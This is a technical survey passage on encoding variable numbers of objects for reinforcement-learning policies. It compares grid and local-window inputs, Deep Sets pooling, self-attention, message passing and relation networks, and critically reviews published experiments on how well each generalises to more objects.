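A grid encoding divides the scene into cells and gives each feature its own plane, a sheet of numbers with one entry per cell. A red cube appears as a 1 at its position in both the "red" and "cube" planes. The input has height × width × planes entries, so its size does not depend on the number of objects as long as no plane is reserved for a particular object. Takahagi and colleagues removed the dependence on the number of agents by putting all the other agents in one plane.

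A camera image works the same way, with pixels as cells. Wilson and Hermans trained a policy that read images of 84 × 84 pixels in three colours, which is 21,168 numbers however many objects there are. They trained it in simulation with ten cubes, then ran it on a real robot with one cube, 20 cubes, ten pieces of cutlery and five crumpled paper balls. They concluded that it generalised well to these collections, but the test was lenient. The goal was a square 25 cm wide, they ran only five trials with each new collection, and the objects always started in a cluster because the policy often got stuck when they were scattered.

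Grids are also inefficient. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Swarm Systems* (2018) points out that the input grows linearly with the number of features, because each feature needs its own plane. One extra feature adds 36 numbers on a 6×6 board and 10,000 on a 100×100 map. *Entity-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a post introducing software for inputs with a variable number of objects, calls image observations too inefficient for most interesting applications.

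Even when the input length is fixed, its statistics change with the number of objects. On a 6×6 board with eight planes, nine objects with two features each fill 18 of the 288 entries, while sixteen objects fill 32. The sums in the first layer grow and can leave the range they had in training. The board size must now stay fixed instead, because a 7×7 board has 392 entries. Two objects in the same cell can also merge into one.

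### The Game of Hidden Rules

Mathew, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules*, compared such a grid with object slots on the same puzzle. A 6×6 board holds nine pieces, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. The player drops the pieces one by one into four corner buckets and learns only whether the game accepts each move. A hidden rule determines which moves are accepted. For example, each colour might have its own bucket, or the pieces might have to leave in reading order.

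The grid encoding has one 6 × 6 plane per shape and one per colour, for a total of 6 × 6 × 8 = 288 binary entries. The slot encoding gives each of the nine pieces 20 entries, which are one-hot codes for colour (4), shape (4), column (6) and row (6). Both agents also receive the six most recent successful boards and the moves made on them. Both use a transformer, a network that relates the vectors in a list to one another by attention.

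The better encoding depended on the rule. When each colour had its own bucket, the slot agent needed a median of 565 moves before it began a sustained run of correct ones, and the grid agent needed 9,527. The grid agent's actions name a cell and a bucket, so it had to learn separately for each cell where a red piece goes. When each piece had to go to the nearest bucket, the grid agent was faster, needing 273 moves to the slot agent's 667.

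Mathew and colleagues then tested the grid agent with pieces in new positions. In training, pieces stood only on the white squares of a checkerboard, but in the test they could stand anywhere. Error rates rose from about 25–35% to 55–75% for most rules and exceeded 80% for several position-based rules. Two of these position-based rules give each quarter of the board its own bucket, so choosing buckets at random would be wrong only 75% of the time. Mathew and colleagues suggest that the agent relied partly on position-specific patterns. A simpler cause may be that the entries for the 18 black squares were zero throughout training, so their input weights never changed, just like those of an unfilled padded slot.

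They did not test the grid agent with a different number of pieces. They trained the slot agent on nine pieces and tested it on sixteen, and errors rose for most rules. The increase was fairly small when colour or shape determined the bucket, and often much larger for rules about order. They chart the error rates for each rule but give no numbers in the text.

Part of that pattern would appear even with a perfect encoding. Under the reading-order rule only one piece may move at a time, so a random first choice is right one time in nine with nine pieces and one time in sixteen with sixteen. Under a colour rule a random bucket is right one time in four, however many pieces there are. So an agent that still guesses some of its moves loses more on the ordering rules as pieces are added. An agent trained on sixteen pieces would have shown how much of the increase was avoidable, but the study did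 not include one.

It is also unclear how sixteen pieces entered a model with nine slots. Mathew and colleagues give the input as 7 × 9 × 24 (seven boards, nine pieces, and 20 entries plus 4 for the bucket) and the output as 36 scores, one for each pair of piece and bucket. Sixteen pieces need 64 scores, and they do not explain the change. In an earlier paper from the same group, *Toward a Metrology for Artificial Intelligence*, Mathew, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the sizes as 7 × n × 24 and 4 × n, which suggests that the code adapts to n.

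A transformer can process sixteen vectors with the weights it learned on nine, but the final layer in the 2026 design turns a single summary vector into a fixed number of scores. The experimenters may have built sixteen slots and left seven empty in training, in which case those slots' own weights would be untrained. Or they may have fed in nine pieces at a time and refilled the slots as pieces left the board, in which case the network never handled more than nine pieces at once and the test did not measure extrapolation. Without knowing how the sixteen pieces were handled, the result is weak evidence that object slots extrapolate.

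### A window around the agent

A local window is a small grid centred on the agent, so the observation length does not depend on the number of objects or the size of the map. If N objects are spread evenly over an area A, a window of area w contains Nw/A of them on average. For example, a 5×5 window on a 12×12 grid with ten objects contains about 1.7. With twenty objects it contains about 3.5, but if the map also doubles in area, the average stays at 1.7. A local window therefore works well with more objects if the map grows in proportion, but it becomes crowded if the map stays the same size.

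The best evidence for local views comes from a test of map size in Karel, a grid world where an agent moves, turns, and picks up or puts down markers. Trivedi and colleagues reported in 2021 that short learned programs generalised to much larger Karel grids than neural networks did. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, noticed that the programs received only a few facts about the cells around the agent, while one of the networks received the whole grid.

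They gave a plain fully connected network the same local facts plus the agent's last action, because some situations look identical up close. For example, an agent on a staircase sees the same cells whether it is climbing or descending. They trained on 8×8 or 12×12 grids, depending on the task, and tested at 100×100 without further training. The table gives average scores at the training size and then at 100×100, where 1 is the best possible score. The first two rows are Trivedi and colleagues' results.

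| Network and input | StairClimber | Maze | TopOff | FourCorner | Harvester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, whole grid | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.01 | 0.29 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.00 |
| LSTM (a network with memory), local view | 0.13 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.04 | 0.63 → 0.15 | 0.36 → 0.37 | 0.32 → 0.02 |
| Fully connected network, local view and last action | 1.00 at both sizes | 1.00 at both sizes | 1.00 at both sizes | 1.00 at both sizes | 0.59 → 0.04 |

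The perfect scores at 100×100 are less surprising given how few different inputs the network can receive. Karel's local facts are four yes-or-no values: whether the cells ahead, to the left and to the right are clear, and whether a marker is present. With five possible last actions, there are at most 16 × 5 = 80 different inputs after the first step, on a grid of any size. A large grid can produce these inputs in a new sequence, but almost all of them could have appeared in training.

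The convolutional network's failure is therefore weak evidence about neural networks in general, because a simpler network succeeded with a different input. But the input does not fully explain the difference, since the LSTM also had a local view and failed on most tasks, often at the size it was trained on. Rajabpour and colleagues attribute this to LSTMs being harder to train. They also tried 216 combinations of training settings for their own network and took the other networks' scores from the older study, so tuning may account for part of the gap. When a network fails on larger scenes, retraining it on only the facts that a hand-written solution would use is worth trying before replacing it.

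In Harvester, the agent has to collect markers from all over the grid, but a local view does not show where the remaining ones are. The fully connected network scored 0.59 even at the training size, where the convolutional network with the whole grid reached 0.90. Neither network could do the task at 100×100.

Rajabpour and colleagues also proposed a harder maze with corridors two cells wide, where an agent often has no wall to follow. They posed the problem for an agent that senses only the cells around it. A network with memory scored 0.09 at the training size of 20×20 and 0.11 at 100×100. A program written with a language model's help scored 1.00 at both sizes, but it reads the positions of every wall and the goal. They present the maze as a task where programs have a real advantage, but the comparison again mixes the difference between networks and programs with a difference in what each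 can observe.

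## Pooling over a set of objects

Nearest-object lists and local windows keep the input short by leaving objects out. A policy can instead apply the same small network to every object separately and combine the outputs into one fixed-length vector. This combining step is called pooling, and it usually takes the sum, mean, maximum or minimum.

### One network for every entity

Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, gave this approach its standard form. For the cube robot it has three steps:

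1. A network φ reads one cube's features and returns a vector of, say, 256 numbers. The same weights process every cube.
2. Pooling adds these vectors position by position, which leaves a single vector of 256 numbers.
3. A second network ρ turns that vector into an action.

In one line, with xᵢ for the features of cube i:

action = ρ(Σᵢ φ(xᵢ))

The network also needs the robot's own state, which is four numbers in the running example. Zhou and colleagues copied the robot's state into every cube's list. In the running example, φ would then read 4 + 6 = 10 numbers per cube, which would let it work out where the cube is relative to the gripper. The alternative is to join the robot's state to the pooled vector just before ρ.

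The network accepts any number of cubes because no weight is tied to a particular input slot. φ runs once per cube, and ρ always takes 256 numbers as input. Addition gives the same total in any order, so the policy is also permutation invariant. Zhou and colleagues' policy has 140,292 parameters for any number of cubes. Their three-cube MLP has 150,020 and would need another 14,592 to handle six.

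Pooling removes several causes of failure because the input fits the network for any number of cubes, no empty slot has untrained weights, and every cube trains the same φ. However, a one-hot category that never appeared in training still activates untrained weights in φ.

### What the construction can represent

Adding up all the objects need not lose information. Zaheer and colleagues proved that if the objects come from a countable collection, meaning one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, then a function of a set is permutation invariant exactly when it can be written as ρ(Σ φ(x)) for some functions φ and ρ.

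To prove this, let φ give entity number c the value 4⁻ᶜ. The set containing entities 1 and 3 then has the sum 0.25 + 0.015625 = 0.265625, and no other set has that sum. Since the sum identifies the set, ρ can return whatever answer the function requires. A single number can therefore represent the whole set, provided that no entity appears twice.

Positions on a table are real numbers, which are not countable. For these, Zaheer and colleagues proved the result only for sets of a fixed size, and they conjectured that it holds in general. Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2019), in *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets*, showed that the conjecture fails for continuous functions. A neural network is continuous, so a small change in its input makes only a small change in its output. The 4⁻ᶜ code is not continuous, because two neighbouring positions can have very different numbers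 c.

Wagstaff and colleagues then found exactly how large the pooled vector must be under the continuity requirement when each entity is a single real number. Representing every continuous permutation-invariant function of up to M entities takes at least M positions, and M are enough. For example, sum pooling with fewer than M positions cannot represent the maximum of M numbers. A similar limit applies if the network pools by maximum. Entities with several features need at least as many positions, since a single number is a special case.

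The guarantee therefore holds only up to a maximum number of objects, set by the width of the pooled vector. Many useful functions, such as the mean, need a much narrower vector. When Wagstaff and colleagues trained networks to predict the median of a set, the width beyond which the error stopped falling grew roughly in line with the size of the set but stayed below it.

A bigger gap for policies is that the theorem guarantees that a suitable φ and ρ exist, but not that training will find them. Suppose the task is to report how many cubes are on the table, and φ returns 1 for every cube, so the sum s is the number of cubes. If every training scene has three cubes, ρ(s) = s and ρ(s) = 3 both give the correct answer. Only the first is correct with four cubes, and nothing in the training data favours it.

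### What each kind of pooling hides

At one position of the pooled vector, one entity, perhaps a cube that has not reached its goal, might have the value 9 while all the others have 2.

| Entities | Sum | Mean | Maximum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 4.33 | 9 | 2 |
| 10 | 27 | 2.70 | 9 | 2 |
| 30 | 67 | 2.23 | 9 | 2 |

A ρ trained on sums near 13 receives 67 with thirty entities, which is far outside its training range. However, the sum preserves the number of entities. If φ puts a 1 in some position for every entity, that position of the pooled vector equals N.

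The mean always stays within the range of the individual values, but a single unusual entity shifts it less as the number of entities grows. With three entities it lifts the mean 2.33 above the value 2 that the others share, and with thirty it lifts it by only 0.23. If ρ learned that a mean above 3 signals unfinished work, it misses the cube at ten entities, where the mean is 2.7. The mean is also the same for one undelivered cube out of three as for ten out of thirty. Passing N to ρ as an extra input restores the count, but ρ never received N = 30 in training.

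The maximum stays at 9, but it would also be 9 if all thirty entities had that value. A policy can therefore learn from it whether any cube is still away from its goal, but not how many are. The maximum is also taken separately for each vector component, so it can combine values from different entities. If φ output the coordinates of two cubes at (3, 1) and (1, 4) unchanged, the maximum would be (3, 4), where there is no cube. So φ has to learn features that remain useful after the maximum is taken.

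Because min(x) = −max(−x), a flexible φ and ρ can turn the minimum into the maximum and vice versa. In the table, the minimum does not show the unusual entity at all. It is the natural choice for scores such as distance, where the smallest value matters most.

The maximum and minimum depend somewhat on the number of entities. If the values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the largest of N averages N/(N + 1), which is 0.75 for three entities, 0.91 for ten and 0.97 for thirty. In training with three entities, any one position of the pooled vector could have reached these values, but most positions were rarely near 1 at the same time, as they are with thirty.

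*On Transferring Transferability* (2025) cites a proof that a network that pools by mean can approximate, at any set size, every function that is uniformly continuous in the Wasserstein-1 distance. This is the average distance that the elements of one set must move to match the other. The proof also shows that pooling by maximum does the same for the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest gap between an element of either set and its nearest counterpart in the other. The Wasserstein-1 distance between the set in the table and a set in which every value is 2 is 7/3 with three entities and 7/30 with thirty, while the Hausdorff distance is 7 in both cases. So the mean suits questions about proportions, and the maximum suits questions about whether something is present. This result also concerns only what the networks can represent, not what they learn from small sets.

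Designers often keep the sum and normalise it afterwards. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of the vector's positions from each position and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose the unusual entity has the vector (9, 1, 2) and the others have (2, 1, 3):

| Entities | Sum | After layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | (13, 3, 8) | (1.22, −1.22, 0.00) |
| 10 | (27, 10, 29) | (0.59, −1.41, 0.82) |
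| 30 | (67, 30, 89) | (0.21, −1.31, 1.11) |

The pooled values no longer grow with the count, so ρ's inputs stay in a familiar range. But the vector drifts towards (0, −1.22, 1.22), the normalised vector of the ordinary entities. Multiplying a vector by a positive constant does not change its normalised form, so normalising the sum gives the same result as normalising the mean, and the count is lost. Unlike a plain mean, a normalised sum keeps the overall spread constant, which may be why Mambelli and colleagues' policies held up better with it.

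### Pooling beyond the training count

The best pooling for a task depends on how the right answer changes as objects are added. Zaheer and colleagues chose a task that favours the sum, training networks to add up at most ten digits and testing them on up to 100. Their network generalised much better than two recurrent networks, which read the digits one after another. When the digits were handwritten, accuracy fell as the sets grew, but about as much as you would expect from unavoidable reading errors. If the network misreads 1% of single digits, the chance of at least one error among 50 is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%.

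An experiment with a sorting robot had the opposite result. In *Zero-shot Sim-to-Real Transfer with Modular Priors*, Lee, Mou and colleagues (2018) trained a policy to sort three classes of object into three bins. The policy received the class labels of the objects in the bin below the camera and chose among seven actions, such as moving to another bin or grasping an object of a given class. They trained it in a simple simulation with three objects per bin and tested it with 5, 10 and 100.

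The policy that pooled by maximum did not get worse as objects were added. The mean did well, and the sum did worst of the three. To choose an action, the policy only needs to know whether the bin holds an object of the wrong class, not how many objects it holds. Lee and colleagues also trained a padded network with room for 300 objects. It learned slightly faster than the others, but its performance dropped sharply as objects were added. They explained that training had never activated most of its inputs. The simulation assumed perfect grasps, so crowding did not make it harder to pick from a bin of 100 objects than from a bin of three. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of the encoding, but it does not show that a real arm could sort 100 objects.

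Karch, Colas and colleagues (2020) found a mixed result for sum pooling in *Deep Sets for Generalization in RL*. Their agent moved around a two-dimensional world and followed goals written in English, such as "grasp red cat". Each training scene had three objects, drawn from 32 types. The policy scaled each object's features by a vector computed from the goal, passed each object through a shared network, summed the outputs, and used a final network to turn the sum into an action. Some goals never appeared in training.

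As objects were added, the policy kept a reasonable success rate on the training goals up to about ten objects, but its success on unseen goals fell quickly. Karch and colleagues blamed the sum, because its size changes with the number of objects and the final network had been trained only on sums over three objects. They contrasted the sum with the agent's learned reward function, which checks each object separately and counts the goal as reached if any object satisfies it. This is equivalent to taking a maximum, so in principle extra objects do not affect the result.

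The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training a policy with another kind of pooling. The width of the pooled vector may also have contributed. They set the width to the number of objects times the number of features per object, citing Wagstaff and colleagues on the need for a wide vector. Because they trained with three objects, the vector was less than a third as wide as their rule would require for ten. They suggested varying the number of objects during training.

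Pooling can also be learned. Soelch, Akhundov and colleagues (2019) compared fixed pooling with recurrent networks that learn how to combine the entities in *On Deep Set Learning and the Choice of Aggregations*. They found that results depended heavily on the choice of pooling, and that learned pooling generalised better to set sizes outside the training range.

### When objects affect one another

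The most thorough test of pooling on a robot is still the one by Zhou and colleagues, first released in 2022. They first defined the entity-factored Markov decision process, a class of problems in which the order of objects cannot matter. Its state consists of the robot's state u and the states e₁ to e_N of the entities, each with its own goal gᵢ. Each entity has a reward that depends only on eᵢ, gᵢ and u, and a rule combines these rewards, for example by requiring that every goal be met. Reordering the entities together with their goals changes neither the combined reward nor the transition probabilities.

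Their value-iteration proof that the optimal Q-function ignores the order, outlined earlier, rests on one substitution. Write σs for the state s with its entities in another order, and σg for the goals in the same new order. A round of value iteration adds up, over all possible next states, the probability of each state times its estimated value V. Adding over every state t covers the same states as adding over every reordered state σt, so

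Σₜ P(t | σs, a) V(t, σg) = Σₜ P(σt | σs, a) V(σt, σg) = Σₜ P(t | s, a) V(t, g)

The last step uses the symmetry of the physics and the fact that the previous round's estimate ignores the order.

They compared four policies that differed only in the network: an MLP on the concatenated input, Deep Sets, and two relational networks, which let entities exchange information before the sum. One relational network used attention and the other used graph convolution, which mixes each entity's vector with those of its neighbours. They trained each policy on three cubes or three switches, with five random seeds, and tested it on one to six. A fifth policy, used as a reference, solved one sub-task at a time with a separately trained skill, in an order fixed by hand. It could still fail, for instance by knocking one cube off the table while pushing another.

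The MLP learned to flip three switches but never learned to push three cubes. The pooled and relational policies matched or beat the hand-coordinated reference in most of the tests with other numbers of objects, and clearly beat it with six switches. Although Deep Sets was the simplest of the three, it extrapolated at least as well as the relational networks in most tasks and tended to learn fastest.

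Zhou and colleagues summarise the advantage over the MLP as a success rate 50 times higher on the extrapolation tests. That ratio is a poor measure of extrapolation, because the MLP could not push even three cubes. The switch task is the fairer comparison, because the MLP learned the training task but failed completely with more than three switches. When Zhou and colleagues trained networks to copy 5,000 demonstrations of three-cube pushing, the MLP's success rate stayed near zero while the attention policy's came close to 100%, so a lack of exploration was not the MLP's only problem.

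All these pushing results come from the main tests, with collisions between cubes turned off. With collisions on, the attention policy often beat Deep Sets. The reason probably lies in the form of their Deep Sets policy. Its ρ was a single matrix W with an offset b, followed by the function tanh, which squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1:

action = tanh(Σᵢ W φ(xᵢ) + b)

Each cube therefore contributes a separate term to the movement of the gripper. φ can learn to output values near zero for a delivered cube, so that adding three delivered cubes barely changes the action. However, whether cube 1 will hit cube 2 on the way to its goal depends on both positions, and no term contains both.

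A ρ with more layers could in principle combine the information, and the guarantee of Zaheer and colleagues assumes a flexible ρ. Zhou and colleagues tried a two-layer ρ in the version without collisions. It did better than the plain matrix on the training task with three cubes but clearly worse with five or six. It also did better at pushing one cube into place and then stacking another on it, after training on pushing and stacking separately. In these experiments, a more flexible ρ helped with complex tasks at a known count but hurt extrapolation to higher counts. A matrix can only extrapolate linearly from the training sums, whereas a flexible ρ can fit any curve through them, and training doesn't constrain how that curve continues beyond them.

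Zaheer and colleagues also described a cheap way to let objects influence one another before the final sum. In the simplest case, with one number per entity, a layer computes for each entity

yᵢ = f(λxᵢ + γ Σⱼ xⱼ)

where f is a simple nonlinear function and λ and γ are two learned weights. They proved that a standard layer treats all entities alike, so that reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way, only if its weights have this form. Several such layers can be stacked at any N. Every entity then receives the total over all the others, but it still cannot single out the one cube in its way. The second term also grows with the count, so they suggested a version that replaces the sum with a maximum, which worked better in some applications.

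### Newer comparisons

In recent experiments, no encoder was clearly best even when the number of elements stayed fixed. Gupta, Crowe and colleagues (2026), in *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, trained policies to act on a set of weighted guesses about something hidden, such as the position of a moving target. They compared a Deep Sets encoder that takes a weighted average, an encoder that takes the maximum, and a Set Transformer, which relates the guesses to one another by attention. All three had about 108,000 parameters and were trained with PPO.

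When a simulated four-legged robot had to find a target that it could rarely see, the average succeeded in 59% of episodes, attention in 43% and the maximum in 29%. In a task of naming a hidden whole number between 1 and 50 from noisy readings, the maximum was right 57% of the time, the average 31% and attention 22%. In a third task, a search for five radio beacons, the average and the maximum both reached about 97% of the beacons, while attention reached 21%. Attention rose to 95% after the network had first learned to reconstruct the set of guesses, so it had the capacity for the task but was hard to train from reward alone. The number of guesses was the same in training and testing, at 50 in the number task and 100 in the others. The study therefore compares how well the encoders learn but does not test whether they generalise to other counts.

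Designers of policies for varying counts now tend to avoid the plain sum. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a transformer policy that takes the mean of its output vectors. The paper rules out summing them because the sum scales badly with the number of objects, and reports that the mean worked best in early experiments, without giving figures.

Mattes, Abdeldayem and colleagues (2026), in *Object Count Generalization Is an Interface Problem*, use the minimum instead. Their robot starts with a fixed skill that moves a single cube to a goal. One learned policy picks the next cube, and another adjusts the skill's inputs and commands so that the arm avoids the other cubes. For each other cube, a shared network computes a few bounded scores from its position relative to the chosen cube, the goal and the robot. The policy then keeps the smallest value of each score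 across those cubes. Mattes and colleagues chose the minimum because the robot is most likely to hit the nearest obstacle, and because a cube 5 cm away gives the same score among three cubes as among thirty.

This system was trained in simulation on one to seven cubes, which the robot had to build into stacks of three. Whole-task success stayed at 92% or higher with up to twenty cubes and fell to 48% with thirty. At every count, 75% to 84% of attempts placed the chosen cube. But the robot knocked an average of 0.17 placed cubes out of position per attempt with three cubes and 0.64 with thirty. This suggests that the pooled scores remained usable for placing the chosen cube and that crowding caused most of the loss. Pooling with a minimum may also have contributed, since it hides how many neighbours are close.

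Another of their tests shows that pooling by minimum is not enough by itself to handle more cubes than in training. They trained a version that used the same minimum over the neighbouring cubes but chose its adjustment to the skill's input only once, at the start of each episode. It reached at least 83% success at the cube counts it was trained on. At ten cubes it completed 60% of episodes, against 98% for the full system, and at twenty it completed 8%, against 95%.

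## Attention, graph networks and relation networks

Suppose a table has four places in a row, A to D. Cubes 1, 2 and 3 stand on A, B and C, and each has to move one place to the right. Only D is free, so the robot has to push cube 3 first, then cube 2, then cube 1. Whether cube 1 can move depends on where cube 2 stands, and a network that processes each cube separately cannot take that into account before it pools.

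### What pooling leaves to the last network

Deep Sets can still solve this puzzle in principle. φ could mark each cube's position and goal in a long vector, and ρ could then compare every goal with every occupied position. But *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?* (2019) proves that φ cannot do part of this comparison in advance, so ρ would have to do all of it. Let g(x, y) be a quantity that is zero exactly when x = y, such as the distance between one cube's goal and another cube's position. If g(x, y) were a sum f(x) + f(y), then setting y = x would give 2f(x) = 0 for every x. So f would be zero everywhere, and g would be zero even when x and y differ.

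A nonlinear ρ can get around this for two objects. If φ returns x and x², ρ can compute (x − y)² as 2(x² + y²) − (x + y)². With ten objects, the same two sums give only their overall spread, not which pair is close together. The 2019 paper argues that Deep Sets therefore needs many training examples for tasks that compare pairs. In its experiments, graph networks generalised better than Deep Sets on the task of finding the two objects farthest apart.

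*Exponential Separations in Symmetric Neural Networks* (2022) goes further and constructs functions of a set that need exponentially many neurons in Deep Sets but that self-attention approximates efficiently. *Polynomial Width is Sufficient for Set Representation with High-dimensional Features* (2023) points out that the proof assumes the networks are complex analytic, a strict smoothness condition on functions of complex numbers. Even the function that returns x from x + iy violates this condition, although an ordinary network can compute it easily. The size of the gap between Deep Sets and self-attention is therefore still unknown for ordinary networks.

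### Self-attention

Self-attention gives each entity a weighted average of information from all the entities. Three learned matrices turn entity i's vector into a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The weight that entity i gives to entity j depends on how well i's query matches j's key:

wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ / √d)

aᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here d is the length of a key. The first line is the softmax function again, so the weights for each entity are positive and add up to 1.

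Suppose training on the row of cubes has produced matrices that make each query a one-hot code of the cube's goal, each value a one-hot code of the cube's place, and each key 8 times that value. With four places, d = 4 and √d = 2. Cube 1's goal is B, where cube 2 stands, so cube 2's key scores 8/2 = 4 against cube 1's query and the other two keys score 0. Cube 1's attention weight on cube 2 is e⁴/(e⁴ + 2) ≈ 0.96.

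| Cube | Goal | Weight on cube 1 | Weight on cube 2 | Weight on cube 3 | Result at its goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| 2 | C | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 3 | D | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

No cube stands on D, so nothing matches cube 3's query and its attention weight spreads evenly. The result is still useful because its position for D holds 0. A small shared network can then take each cube's result and original vector and mark cube 3 as free to move. The policy pools the cubes' vectors and computes the action as before. Most designs run several sets of matrices, called heads, in parallel, so that one head can match goals with places while another matches cubes with the gripper.

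### Message passing

A graph network treats entities as the nodes of a graph and links some or all of them. In each round, a shared network M computes a message along every link, and another shared network U updates each node from the sum of its messages:

mᵢ = Σⱼ M(hᵢ, hⱼ), over all j linked to i

hᵢ′ = U(hᵢ, mᵢ)

Suppose each cube's vector h holds its position, its goal and a counter that starts at 0. M returns 1 plus cube j's counter if cube j is on cube i's goal, and 0 otherwise. U stores the sum as the new counter. After one round, the counters for cubes 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 1 and 0, so only cube 3's goal is clear. After a second round they are 2, 1 and 0, the number of cubes that must move before each one. One round is enough to choose the next push, but finding the full order takes as many rounds as there are links in the longest chain of blocked cubes.

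Self-attention is a special case of a graph network in which every pair of objects is linked and the message from j to i is wᵢⱼvⱼ, the attention weight times j's value vector. Graph networks also let a designer leave links out, for example by linking each cube only to its nearest neighbours. Information from distant cubes can still reach a cube over several rounds of message passing, whereas a list of nearest objects leaves those cubes out.

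### Relation networks

A relation network applies one function to every pair of objects and adds up the results. Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, gave it this form:

output = f(Σᵢ Σⱼ g(oᵢ, oⱼ))

where f and g are MLPs. For the row of cubes, let g return eight numbers. When it compares a cube with itself, it puts a 1 at the cube's place in the first four numbers. When it compares two different cubes and the second stands on the first one's goal, it puts a 1 at the first cube's place in the last four. Adding up all nine pairs gives (1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0), which are the occupied places and the places of blocked cubes. Subtracting one from the other leaves (0, 0, 1, 0), so f can send the gripper to the cube on C.

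The function g can compute anything about a pair, whereas an attention head computes one number per pair and uses it to scale a value that depends only on entity j. Santoro and colleagues also compared the design with an MLP, which reads all objects at once and would have to learn the same comparison n² times, once for each pair of slots. On CLEVR, a question-answering dataset about pictures of simple solids, their relation network answered 95.5% of questions correctly, against 92.6% for people.

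The price of comparing pairs is computation that grows with the square of the count:

| Mechanism | Operations per layer | 3 cubes | 6 cubes | 30 cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sets | N runs of φ | 3 | 6 | 30 |
| Self-attention, one head | N² weights | 9 | 36 | 900 |
| Message passing, all linked | N(N − 1) messages | 6 | 30 | 870 |
| Message passing, up to 4 neighbours | at most 4N messages | 6 | 24 | 120 |
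| Relation network | N² runs of g | 9 | 36 | 900 |

Computing an attention weight takes one dot product, while each evaluation of g takes a full pass through an MLP. The number of learned weights does not depend on N in any of these designs. With one to three cubes, Zhou and colleagues found that their attention policy took significantly longer to compute an action than Deep Sets or an MLP. Total training time was similar for all three because the simulator took up most of it.

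A relation network's sum also grows faster than a Deep Sets sum. Going from three cubes to six doubles the number of terms in Deep Sets but quadruples it in a relation network, so normalisation matters more in a relation network.

### Box-World

*Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues, 2018) was among the first papers to put self-attention inside a deep reinforcement-learning agent. It introduced Box-World, a puzzle in which an agent moves around a 12 × 12 pixel room containing keys and locked boxes. The colour of a lock shows which key opens it, and most boxes contain another key. One box contains a gem, which earns 10 points and ends the level. Each key works only once, and opening a wrong box makes the gem unreachable, so the agent has to work out which boxes lead to the gem before it uses a key.

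In training, the path to the gem was one to four boxes long, with up to four dead-end branches. The agent with attention solved more than 98% of the levels, while a control agent with extra convolutional layers instead of attention solved less than 75%. One round of attention was enough when the dead-end branches were one box long, but branches three boxes long needed more.

Zambaldi and colleagues then tested both agents, without further training, on paths of 6, 8 and 10 boxes. The attention agent solved more than 88% of the levels at each length. The control agent solved 5% at length 6 and none at 8 or 10. In another test, reaching the gem required pairings of key and lock that had never been on the correct path in training. The attention agent solved 97% of those levels and the control agent 13%. In one attention head, most of each key's attention weight was on the locks it could open.

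The network always had the same number of entities, although these results are often cited as evidence that attention generalises to more objects. Convolutional layers turned the image into a grid of cells, and each cell counted as one entity whether it held a box or bare floor. A longer path changed the contents of the cells but not the number of attention weights. The experiment shows that attention can apply a learned rule about keys and locks more times in a row than in training.

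Zambaldi and colleagues also varied the number of units the agent controlled, in a small task from the strategy game StarCraft II. The agent trained with two marines (infantry units) collecting minerals and was then tested with five. The best of the attention agent's training runs generalised better than the control agent, but results varied widely between runs and the advantage shrank with larger networks. They concluded that the question needed more work. Here too the entities were the cells of a grid, so the number of entities inside the network stayed fixed.

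### One cube among distractors

Mambelli and colleagues did change the number of entities. Their three-fingered robot had to push a chosen cube along the floor to its target or lift it to a target in the air. They trained each policy using PPO, with three cubes and five random seeds, and tested it with up to nine distractors. The score was the share of the target's volume that the cube filled at the end of the episode, and the task looked solved at around 80%.

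All the policies had the same outer parts. Small networks turned each cube, each finger and the goal into vectors of equal length, an encoder reduced them to one vector z, and an MLP turned z into an action. Only the encoder differed:

- Attention: z = LN(f(Σᵢ aᵢ))
- Relation network: z = LN(f(Σᵢ Σⱼ g(oᵢ, oⱼ)))
- Linear relation network: z = LN(f(Σᵢ g(oᵢ, o_goal)))

LN is layer normalisation, f is a learned matrix in the linear version, and g is a four-layer MLP. The paper introduces the linear relation network, which compares each cube and finger only with the goal. With nine cubes and three fingers, it computes 9 + 3 = 12 relations. The full relation network also counts the goal as an object and computes 13² = 169.

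Both relation networks learned the two tasks almost perfectly. The attention policies took longer to train, varied more between seeds and ended with lower scores. They failed completely with more than two added cubes, while the relation networks kept their training performance at every count tested.

To find out why, Mambelli and colleagues plotted the vector z in two dimensions for 200 episodes at each object count. The attention encoder's vectors moved to a different region as the count changed, so the MLP that chose the action received inputs unlike those in training. The relation networks' vectors stayed in the same region. In the linear version, relations involving distractors were much smaller than those involving the fingers or the chosen cube, so each extra distractor added little to the sum.

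The ablations, in which they removed or changed one part of the linear network at a time, show which parts this depended on:

- **No relations.** When g read each object alone, without the goal, the policy could not learn the task even with three cubes. The goal carries the identifier of the chosen cube, so a function that sees one cube at a time cannot tell whether that cube is the right one.
- **Average instead of layer normalisation.** This hurt the policy only when they added cubes.
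- **Length of z.** They used 25 numbers. With 10, success fell slowly to about 60% at nine objects. With 50 or 100, the policy did slightly better in training but lost about 5% and 20% when tested with up to nine distractors.

The last result resembles what Zhou and colleagues found with a larger ρ, which also helped at the training count and hurt beyond it.

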